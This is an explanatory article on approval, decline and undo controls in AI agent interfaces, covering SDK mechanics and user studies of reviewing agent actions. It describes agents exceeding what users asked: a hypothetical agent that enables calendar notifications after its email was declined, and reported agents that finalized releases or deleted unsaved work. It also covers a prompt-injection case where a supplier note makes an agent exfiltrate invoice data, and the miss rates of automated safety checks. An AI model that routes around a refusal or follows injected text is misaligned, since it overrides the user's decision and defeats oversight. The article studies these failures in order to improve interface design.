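# Declining, revising and undoing proposed actions in AI agent interfaces

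## What can a user do about an action an agent proposes or has taken?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. People use agents to send messages, edit files and change records, and agent interfaces let them refuse an action, change it before it runs, or reverse it afterwards. Ordinary software has used confirmation dialogs and undo commands for similar purposes for decades, but people using an agent have to judge actions the agent chose rather than ones they chose themselves.

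Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. A developer specifies which operations exist, such as sending an email, and what inputs each one takes. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a structured request for one of these operations with its inputs filled in. Software other than the model runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another call or finishes, so a single sentence from a user can start a long run of calls. A user can refuse a call because the software can hold it before running it, show it to a person and wait for a decision.

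### One action from proposal to consequence

Suppose a user tells an agent to move Thursday's client meeting to Friday. The agent proposes two tool calls. One changes the calendar entry, and the other emails the six attendees (two colleagues and four of the client's staff).

Either action goes through the same stages, and a user can do less about it at each later stage. The agent proposes the action. The user decides on it, either then or in advance through a setting. Software sends the call to the calendar or mail service, the service carries out the action, and then other people see the result.

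| Control | What it does | Calendar entry | Email to six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, before the action runs | Lets the proposed action run | Moves to Friday | Goes out as drafted |
| Decline, before the action runs | Refuses it, so that it does not run | Stays on Thursday | Nobody receives it |
| Revise, before the action runs | Changes it, by direct editing or by asking the agent for a new version | Moves to a different hour on Friday | Goes out with new wording or fewer recipients |
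| Stop, while the agent is working | Halts the agent; completed steps stay in effect | Stays wherever it was when the agent halted | Stays sent if it has gone; otherwise does not go |
| Undo, after the action | Puts back the state that existed before | Returns to Thursday | Works for some seconds in Gmail, then not at all |
| Compensate, after the action | Makes up for it with a further action, without restoring the earlier state exactly | Moves to a third time if someone has taken the Thursday slot | A second email corrects the first |

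Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a current agent that could take on this errand. Its approval prompt, the screen where the agent pauses for the user's decision, shows a preview of the action and a button that names it, such as Send or Create, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*. Agents don't always show a prompt before acting. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", though the most permissive one is available only for some apps and accounts. Someone who picks it approves the email before the agent writes it, and may never get the chance to decline or revise it.

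Declining an action is easy to confuse with stopping the task, and product labels can add to the confusion. Microsoft's preview documentation for Cowork uses the word Cancel for both. Cancel in the approval prompt makes the agent skip one action and continue with the rest of the request, while Cancel in the conversation controls ends the whole task. A user who has second thoughts about moving the meeting and presses Cancel on the email may therefore find the meeting moved to Friday anyway, with no message to explain the change. Ending the task does not reverse the calendar change if it has already gone through. Cowork also has a soft pause, which waits for the current step to finish, and a hard pause, which interrupts it midway. Interrupting a step while the mail service is handling the request could leave the outcome unknown, because the request was sent but no reply shows whether it took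 effect.

The calendar entry is the easier half of the example, but only up to a point. Google's *Events*, a reference page for developers, explains that software changes an entry by sending new values for some fields, and the calendar leaves the others unchanged. Undoing the change means sending the old values back, which works only if somebody kept them. A new list replaces the old one entirely, so an agent that sends a guest list with only the client's four names drops both colleagues from the meeting.

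The same request includes a setting for who is notified of the change: all guests, only guests outside Google Calendar, or nobody. According to Google (2018), guests who use Google Calendar get the updated event in their own calendars whichever option the organizer chooses, so declining to send the email doesn't hide the change from them. Software can restore the entry to Thursday exactly, but that doesn't help a colleague who saw the move to Friday and gave the Thursday slot to somebody else.

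Email leaves less room to undo an action. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reporter checked the message that ChatGPT planned to send, clicked Allow, and had it in a work inbox seconds later. *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023) explains that Gmail's Undo Send gives a person five seconds by default and 30 at most. A message caught in time comes back as a draft. Gmail calls this interval a "cancellation period", and the feature is closer to a late decline than to an undo. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that there is no other way to recall the message once the interval is over. The button also appears in Gmail, where a person who approved the email from a chat window may not be looking.

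Outlook can delete or replace a sent message only when the sender and recipients belong to the same organization, according to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email in Outlook*. At best, that works for the two colleagues. For the client's staff, the user has to rely on compensation. In a similar case, *Task-State Governance*, a 2026 proposal for agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. The recipients then have two messages when they should have had none, and some may have acted on the first. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how fully software can reverse them.

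### Why going back in the chat does not recall the email

Some agent products let a user return to an earlier point in the conversation. This does not unsend an email the agent has sent since then, though users may naturally expect it to undo everything that happened after that point.

An agent at work has two kinds of state, which *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) represents as a pair, E and W. E is the conversation state, the text in the agent's context. W is the world state, what the agent's actions have changed outside that context. Software can always roll back E by cutting off the end of the context. It can roll back W only in part, and doing so takes further actions, such as deleting a file the agent created. If a user returns from step 9 to step 3 and nothing else happens, the agent continues with E as it was at step 3 and W as it is after step 9.

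Suppose the agent sends the email at step 8 and the user then returns the agent to an earlier step. The agent now has no record of the email that six people received. If the user again asks it to move the meeting, it might email them a second time or assure the user that nobody has been told yet. The user can end up worse off than before the return, because the agent could have drafted a sensible correction while the email was still in its context.

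According to Google's documentation, Rewind, a feature of its kit for building agents, restores a session's state to an earlier point. The later exchanges remain in a log, but the system leaves them out of what it next gives the model. Rewind does not manage external dependencies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a menu that lets a user restore the conversation, the code, or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves the current code in place. To restore code, Claude Code uses checkpoints, which are copies it saves before each prompt from the user. Checkpoints cover edits made with its own file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. A saved copy can restore a file because the program can still access the file, but a saved copy of an email cannot remove the sent message from a client's inbox.

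An interface can at least show which effects an undo will not reverse. The rollback dialog in *Task-State Governance* lists the completed steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should describe an undo by its consequences as well as by the command it reverses, since reverting a local file does not retract a release. For the meeting, a button might read "Return to this point (the email stays sent)".

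### Undo and confirmation before agents

FRESS, a text system Brown University began developing in 1968, reportedly had the first undo feature. Warren Teitelman had built an undo function into the programming system BBN-LISP by 1971, and Bravo, a text editor from the Xerox PARC research center, had an undo command in 1974. In a 1976 report on interactive systems, Lance Miller and John Thomas of IBM wrote that it would be useful to let users "take back" at least their last command. Apple later told developers to make Undo the first item in the Edit menu of every standard Macintosh application.

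By then researchers were asking how far back a user should be able to undo commands, and in what order. James Archer, Richard Conway and Fred Schneider published an article on user recovery and reversal in interactive systems in 1984. The US&R scheme (undo, skip and redo), from about the same time, kept past commands in a branching tree. A user could go back several steps, skip the one bad command and replay the others. A simple stack of commands does not allow that kind of skipping.

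Shneiderman's *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, a list that dates from 1985, advises designers to make actions reversible as far as possible, because people who know they can undo an error are less anxious and more willing to try unfamiliar options. In the 2016 wording, what can be reversed may be a single action or a whole group, such as entering a name and address. Shneiderman gives confirmation much less attention, mentioning the required confirmation of a delete command as an exception to consistency and advising that such exceptions be few. Other designers went further and argued for replacing warnings with undo.

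In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) reduced 168 candidate guidelines from industry and research to 18. They then had 49 design practitioners test the 18 against 20 products, and reworded some of them in response. Guideline 8 is to support efficient dismissal, so that users can easily dismiss or ignore an AI service they do not want. Guideline 9 is to support efficient correction, so that users can easily edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.

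The products were of their time, and less was at stake. A shopping site's recommendations met the guideline on dismissal because a participant could scroll past them. A voice assistant met the one on correction because it showed "Tap to Edit" under a new reminder. Ignoring a recommendation has no consequences, but ignoring an agent that has standing permission to write to clients lets it write to them. Guideline 9 also groups editing and recovery together. Whether the fix comes before or after the action takes effect hardly matters for a reminder that only its owner will see, but for the meeting email it matters more than anything else about the control.

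### When the user did not choose the action

A confirmation dialog for deleting a file helps catch slips, since the user already knows which file they meant to delete. An approval prompt is harder to answer because the agent has chosen the details, and the user has to learn them from a preview before judging the action. These details can include the recipients, wording and date. Microsoft tells Cowork users to verify recipients, content and other details before they approve, and adds that they are responsible for the actions Copilot takes on their behalf.

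Undo also becomes harder to define. Abowd and Dix, in *Giving undo attention*, encountered a version of this problem in shared editors, where several people change one document at the same time. Earlier formal work on undo had dealt only with single users. In a shared editor, "undo" might mean reversing the latest change to the document or the latest change by the person who pressed the key. An agent is effectively another editor, and a fast one. Suppose the agent moves the meeting and the user then adds an agenda to the calendar entry. Reversing the latest change removes the agenda, but the user wanted to keep the agenda and restore the original date.

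*Alas I am Undone* distinguishes the user's intention to recover from an error, which it calls undo, from the function that returns the system to a previous state. When people correct their own typing, returning to the previous state usually fixes the error, because the last command was usually the mistake. An agent's mistake may lie several calls back, among steps the user never watched. A single request from the user may also take the agent several calls. For example, an agent asked to "move the meeting" might make one call to change the calendar entry and another to notify six people. Undoing that request means restoring the entry and writing to all six people again.

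Asking again may also change parts of the result that the user wanted to keep, because, as Amershi and colleagues point out, AI systems may respond differently to the same input at different times. A user who declines the first email because it gives the wrong time may get a second draft with the right time but no link to the video call, so they have to read the whole email again.

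## What happens when a user declines a proposed action?

When a user declines a proposed action, the software must keep the action from running and report the refusal to the model. The model's request requires a result, and its next step depends on what the software returns.

### How the software holds a call and returns the answer

Vercel's AI SDK is a toolkit for building AI applications, and by default it runs a tool as soon as the model calls it. A developer can instead make a tool wait for the user's approval. Under the procedure in Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, the email about the client meeting would go through these steps:

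1. The model issues a tool call to send the email, with the recipients and text filled in.
2. The SDK returns an approval request in place of a result.
3. The application shows the request to the user, who presses Approve or Deny.
4. The application adds the answer to the conversation, with a reason if there is one.
5. The application runs the agent again on the longer conversation. If the user approved, the SDK now sends the email. If the user declined, the model receives the denial and responds without a result.

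The model does no work on the email between steps 2 and 5. The pending action is saved data, so a user could close the laptop and answer the next morning. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, explains how an application can store a paused run in a database and later resume it from the same point. A prompt in Anthropic's agent toolkit can stay pending indefinitely.

A declined tool never ran, so it has no output to return, and the software has to write the result itself. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, gives the wording. The model receives a message that begins "User rejected the tool call for", followed by the tool's name and the user's reason, and the message has an error status. OpenRouter, a company with a similar toolkit, also returns refusals to the model as error messages. The model therefore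 learns of a refusal in the same place where it would learn that the mail server had failed to respond. Trying again is reasonable after a failed connection and wrong after a refusal, so the wording of the message matters a good deal. (Logs can confuse the two in the same way.)

Cloudflare, a company that hosts web applications, takes a different approach in Code Mode, where the model writes a short program that calls several tools. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, when the program reaches an action that needs approval, the software records the action as pending and ends that run. If the user approves, the software runs the same program again from the start, using the recorded results of calls that have already gone through so that they don't happen twice. If the user rejects the action, the program ends there. Earlier actions stay in effect, and reversing them is a separate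 operation.

An action can still run after the user declines it. LangChain lets developers write a condition that decides which tool calls to hold for review, and the software checks that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer applies, the software ignores the user's answer, even a rejection, and runs the tool. Suppose a developer holds emails only outside office hours, which start at nine. If the agent proposes an email at 8:55 and the user declines it at 9:05, the software still sends it. LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times.

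Vercel says that in its standard chat setup, someone could forge an approval by tampering with the messages that the user's browser sends. The server keeps no record of the conversation and rebuilds it from those messages. Developers can guard against forgery with an experimental setting that makes the server sign each approval request. The signature ties the approval to one tool, one call and one exact set of inputs.

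### The different ways of saying no

Interfaces offer several ways of not approving an action, and they have different consequences for the rest of the task.

| What the user does | What it covers | What it means for the meeting email |
|---|---|---|
| Declines once | This tool call only | This draft does not go out, but the agent can propose another |
| Declines always | Later calls to the same tool as well | The agent cannot email anyone, even to correct a mistake |
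| Declines with a reason | This call, with guidance for the next step | "I'll phone the client instead" tells the agent not to redraft |
| Declines and ends the task | This call and all remaining work | The email does not go out and the agent does nothing more |
| Closes the prompt | Nothing; the user has not decided | The email does not go out, but the agent can ask again later |
| Lets the prompt expire | Whatever the developer has specified | The software rejects the email or refers it to someone else |

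In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a decision normally applies to a single call, identified by its ID. A second draft of the email is a new call with a new ID, so it brings up a new prompt. An application can also let the user reject every call to the same tool for the rest of the run.

Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, part of a standard for connecting agents to the applications people use them in, also defines both "reject once" and "reject always". In a forum post titled *ACP*, a user of Cursor's command-line coding agent complained that it could save an approval but not a refusal. People had to reject every call to an unwanted tool by hand, which the user called tedious in long sessions. A permanent refusal can be too broad, though. Someone who presses "reject always" because of one badly worded email also stops the agent from writing to a colleague about something else.

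A denial is more useful to the agent when it comes with a reason. Qoder's *User input*, documentation for a coding agent, advises developers to include a short one with every denial so that the agent can choose another approach or explain why it did not perform the operation. Anthropic's toolkit lets an application block a call and tell the model what the user wants instead, or send a completely new instruction.

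Besides "reject", LangChain has an answer called "respond", meant for tools whose purpose is to ask a person a question. The model receives the text of that answer as a successful tool result. If a developer mistakenly uses "respond" to pass on a user's refusal to email a client, the agent may go on to report that it sent the email.

Some systems let a refusal end the whole task. Qoder has a separate setting that stops all work immediately after a denial. OpenAI's coding agent Codex accepts both "decline" and "cancel" as answers to an approval request, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. A third-party library for Codex, docs.rs' *codex-cli-sdk 0.0.1*, has a similar pair, "denied" and "abort". According to its code comments, the agent should try an alternative after "denied", but after "abort" it should stop until the user's next command.

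### Closing the prompt is not the same as declining

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, carefully separates a refusal from a closed prompt. A server in this protocol is a program that offers tools, and it can ask the user for information while it works on a request. A calendar server, for instance, might ask which of two calendars to use. The user's application sends back one of three answers:

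- **Accept**: the user explicitly approved the request and submitted any information it asked for.
- **Decline**: the user explicitly refused, for example by clicking Reject or No.
- **Cancel**: the user dismissed the request without making an explicit choice, for example by pressing Escape or clicking outside the dialog.

Under the protocol's recommendations, a server might offer an alternative after a decline and ask again later after a cancel. A browser failing to load also counts as a cancel, so a user may "cancel" a request without seeing it.

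These rules apply to requests for information, but the same distinction between refusing a prompt and closing it is useful for approving actions. A user might close the email prompt to check whether the client is free on Friday. If the software reports this as a refusal, the agent may give up on an email that the user still intends to send. If it reports a refusal as a closed prompt, the agent will ask again about something the user has already decided.

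Developers can't rely on the word "cancel" to tell them which case they have. Vercel's *MCP Elicitation* describes the protocol's "cancel" as the user cancelling the entire operation, which goes well beyond pressing Escape. In the Agent Client Protocol, "cancelled" means that the work that needed permission has been cancelled. In Microsoft's Cowork, Cancel in the approval prompt skips a single action. The Agent Client Protocol at least has a safe rule that agents must not treat answers they don't recognize as approval.

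Users may also never answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* recommends a time limit, after which the software either escalates the request or rejects it automatically. Its sample code for approving expenses sends a reminder after four hours, passes the request to a manager after 24, and stops waiting for approval after seven days. Seven days would be too long for the meeting email, because an approval on the following Sunday would announce a change to a meeting that had already taken place.

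Cloudflare's Code Mode has a cleanup routine that marks paused runs as rejected once they are too old, even though nobody has rejected them. A late approval cannot resume a run marked this way. The software is right to treat the action as rejected, since a user who hasn't responded hasn't given permission. But the agent should not conclude that the user objects to the action. If the action was sending an email, for example, the agent can reasonably mention the unsent message the next time the user returns.

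### What the agent should do after a refusal

To prevent repeated approval requests for the same action, Vercel suggests that developers add an instruction for the model: "When a tool execution is not approved, do not retry it." LangChain builds a similar instruction into its software. If the user declines without giving a reason, the model receives a default message that the tool did not run and that it should not retry the same call unless the user asks.

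The software, rather than the instruction, blocks the action. If the model ignores the instruction and calls the email tool again, the software will normally hold the new call too, so the client receives nothing, but the user faces another prompt. The instruction mainly spares the user from refusing the same thing several times.

"Do not retry" also leaves open what the agent should do instead. It could accept the refusal and finish the rest of the task, offer an alternative, ask the user a question, or end the task. The right choice depends on why the user declined, which the agent can't learn from a click on Deny alone. If the draft gave the wrong time, the user probably wants a corrected version. If the user would rather phone the client, another draft is a nuisance. If the user is having second thoughts about Friday, the agent should stop rearranging the calendar. For tools with side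 effects, LangChain recommends a rejection message that specifies whether the agent should drop the action, check with the user, or look for a less risky way to do it. An interface could offer these options as buttons beside Deny, which would save the user from typing.

If the user declines without giving a reason, it's usually best for the agent to tell them that the email has not been sent and ask what they would like to do. Guessing wrong is worse than asking, especially if the agent starts looking for other ways to reach the same people. For instance, an agent that isn't allowed to send the email could turn on the calendar's guest notifications and get the message to the client that way. This would obey an instruction not to retry the email tool but defeat the user's purpose in declining. The software might not catch it, because developers often attach approval rules to particular tools,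 and a rule that holds every email does not cover calendar notifications.

General guidelines for model behavior also support this. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey user and developer instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. A user's "no" to an email is an instruction, and it's hard to think of a case where those exceptions would apply to it. The document also recommends controlling side effects and staying within bounds to limit the harm from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the point about side effects to agents, which often have to fill in details that the user left out. An agent that switched on notifications after the user declined the email would be filling in a detail but failing to control side effects.

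### Approving some actions and declining others

An agent often proposes several actions at once, and users may want only some of them. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, documentation for a workplace assistant, describes a grouped review with a preview card for each planned change. The user can approve each action, skip it or leave it pending, or approve everything with one button. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, when an agent operates a computer's screen directly, a single approval can cover a sequence such as moving the pointer and clicking, and the user can't accept only part of it.

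Systems also differ in what they do when the user has answered only part of a group. OpenAI's toolkit runs the approved calls, then pauses again for the rest. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a toolkit for web developers that holds the whole group until every item has a valid answer. If the user approves the calendar change but hasn't answered the other requests, OpenAI's toolkit moves the meeting immediately, while TanStack's leaves it on Thursday. Waiting is safer when the actions belong together, because the user can still change the whole plan.

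Partial answers can also fail for technical reasons. LangChain warns that if an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers may run while their prompts still appear to be pending. Answering those prompts again runs the tools a second time, which would, for example, send the same email twice.

Later actions may depend on one that the user has declined. Glean gives the example of an agent that writes a status update in a new document and then posts a link to it in a project tracker. The agent needs the document's address before it can prepare the post, so the user reviews the two changes one after the other. If the user declines the document, the agent has no link and can't make the post as planned.

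Other dependencies are harder for software to detect. In an example from LangChain, a user asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them, and the agent proposes both actions at the same time. LangChain asks for a separate decision on each action. The reviewer approves the archive and declines the deletion, with a message that the rows must go into the archive first. Declining the archive and approving the deletion would destroy data, because the deletion would run without an archive. The deletion needs nothing from the archive step in order to run, so the order matters only because of what the user wanted. An interface could warn the user that the deletion assumes a successful archive, but the developer or the agent would have to specify that dependency.

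When a user rejects an action in Cloudflare's Code Mode, nothing after it in the program runs, whether or not it depends on that action. The result therefore depends on the order in which the model happened to write the steps. If the program moves the meeting to Friday and then sends the email, declining the email leaves the meeting on Friday, but if the email comes first, declining it also prevents the calendar change.

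### The calendar change goes through and the email does not

Suppose the agent proposes both actions for the client meeting together, and the user approves the calendar change and declines the email without giving a reason. The software moves the entry to Friday. It then returns two results to the model, one confirming the change and one reporting that the user declined the email.

The meeting is now on Friday, but the six attendees have received no explanation. Those who use Google Calendar may have noticed the updated entry, but others may turn up on Thursday. The user may have a plan for this, such as phoning the client, or may not have noticed the problem.

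When a user approves moving a meeting from Thursday to Friday but declines the email telling attendees, the agent should not send a reworded email through another tool. It also should not move the meeting back on its own initiative, even though the two actions were meant to go together. The user has not withdrawn approval for the calendar change, so moving the meeting back would be a new action that needs its own decision. A good reply would be short: "The meeting is now on Friday at the same time. I haven't emailed anyone, so some people may still expect it on Thursday. Will you tell them yourself, or would you like a different message?"

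The user would have had an easier choice if the interface had shown at the start that the two actions were connected. A line under the email such as "If you decline this, the meeting will still move to Friday" would let a user with doubts about the new day decline both. That works only if the calendar change is still waiting for approval. In OpenRouter's toolkit, calls that don't need approval run immediately, while the others wait for the user. If a developer considers calendar changes harmless enough to run without approval, the meeting will already be on Friday when the user first sees the email.

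## How often do people decline or correct agents, and do they catch the dangerous actions?

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A permission prompt is a request to approve a single tool call, often a shell command. A plan describes what the agent intends to do over many calls.

The 3% partly reflects how harmless the requests are, so it isn't clear evidence of inattention. Coding agents spend much of their time listing files, searching text and running tests, which users seldom have a reason to refuse. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a user who read every word would still approve 99%. To measure how well people review, researchers have to show them a dangerous action and count how many stop it.

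Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. The 3% therefore covers only the prompts that people have left on.

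People who have used the agent for longer approve less by hand and interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from an earlier Anthropic study. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions that share passes 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Experienced users still supervise the agent, but more by stopping it than by declining its actions. Stopping works well when an agent is drifting off course but badly against a single destructive command, because it doesn't undo completed steps.

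### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check let through. Having testers review the commands the check let through would therefore have raised the total blocked to 943, and the other 110 would still have passed both.

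Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat.

There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A developer working on their employer's database would probably read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

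The experiment also took away the main advantage a user has over an automated check, which is knowing what they meant, because recognizing a clearly dangerous command in somebody else's test project doesn't require that knowledge. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account of the same system, shows why this matters. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to determine whether the user authorized an action. Anthropic tried it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared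 history. A user who read the proposed command could quickly tell whether they had meant that.

False alarms matter too, because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100% in the experiment. In the earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, or about 40. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

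The automated check also did better in real sessions, though this evidence is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

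Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual prompts if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that customers depend on, although most of its testers were less attentive than such review requires.

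### Fewer prompts, in plain language

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. A group of 34 people who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the ones the tasks required.

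Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling, while 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call was outside the assigned task, but approving it seems understandable. More worryingly, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Several differences could explain the gap between this result and Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so they had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan also described each action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a shell command takes some skill to read. Some of Yan's unwanted actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, are also easy to refuse because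 the cost is obvious.

### Showing the reviewer more evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what the approval prompt shows for actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Because of instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent fills a file called report.csv with the complete invoice data, then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent is allowed to send files, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

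The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompt designs. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones, for 960 decisions in total.

| Prompt design | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
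| Exact action | The description and the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original restrictions and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence summary | The same facts as the full log, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were better organized. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated further drop was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so better organization alone may have made no difference.

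The summary may still be worth having, because people decided about five seconds faster with it than with the full log. But both designs took around twice as long as the conventional prompt, and people found them much more demanding. The summary also did not help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files before reaching an attachment.

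Better prompts also made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests, which matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, moving from the conventional prompt to the consequence summary would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm prevented, which could range from a misfiled document to a leaked customer database. The estimate is rough because the fall in legitimate approvals is based on a difference of only 7 requests out of 120.

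For the client meeting, a consequence summary might show that the draft email quotes an internal discussion the user had told the agent to keep private. A conventional prompt would show only a meeting update going to the right six people.

Even with the best design, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Automation did better, as in Anthropic's experiment, although the tests were different. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor behind their summaries block actions on its own. In 120 runs designed to mislead one agent, the number that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When it had partial records and a rule to block anything uncertain, the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

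### What people do in real projects

Experiments can show whether people catch a dangerous action planted by researchers, but not how often they object to an agent's actions in ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects records from open-source developers who chose to log their coding-agent sessions in public. Its second version, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts.

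In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that the result was broken. So developers often object to the agent's work, but mostly after it has finished a turn.

Users also discard much of the code that agents write. Only 59.4% of it survived into a commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project. Users deleted about 30%, and the agent itself rewrote most of the rest. The survival rate was 44.3% in the first release in April, but the rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents improved, because the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

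The pushback figure is an estimate because a language model labeled the messages. In a check of 100 examples, its labels for whether a message was pushback matched human judgments 79% of the time. Much of the pushback also isn't refusal. A user who writes "The tests are failing" is reporting that the agent's code doesn't work, and may have been happy for the agent to try.

An appendix on interruptions supports Anthropic's finding about plans. Claude Code calls a specific tool when it has finished planning and wants to begin the work. This tool makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before the interruption in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in between planning and execution, before the agent has changed any code. The end of planning is a natural pause, and the data show that people use it to step in. But the contrast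 between 0.1% and 14.7% somewhat exaggerates the effect, because users can respond to a pause more easily than to a command that goes by quickly in the middle of a turn.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers object to and how much harm has been done by the time they object. Tang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that shows up in the developer's objections. About 5,800 of the sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some data.

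The most common complaint, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction. In 90.5% of episodes developers lost only effort and trust, and in another 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and in another, an agent deleted work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

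Developers seem to have prompted most of the corrections. The log showed how the problem ended in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The low rate of serious damage may therefore depend partly on people watching, and might not hold for agents that work unattended.

A bigger reason not to take comfort from the 90.5% is that Tang and colleagues could count only the episodes in which a developer complained in the conversation. If the developer fixed the code by hand without comment, or never noticed a problem, the episode isn't in the data. For example, an agent that copies a password into a public file without anyone noticing adds nothing to the count of serious harm. The severity labels also came from a language model and agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. With just eleven severe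 cases, a few wrong labels would change the rate considerably.

SWE-chat detects some of the silent corrections, because it compares the agent's code with what the developer committed. It doesn't show why the developer deleted something, and it misses sessions in which the user gave up and committed nothing, which are likely to be among the worst. Both datasets come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and neither covers people who use agents for email or calendars.

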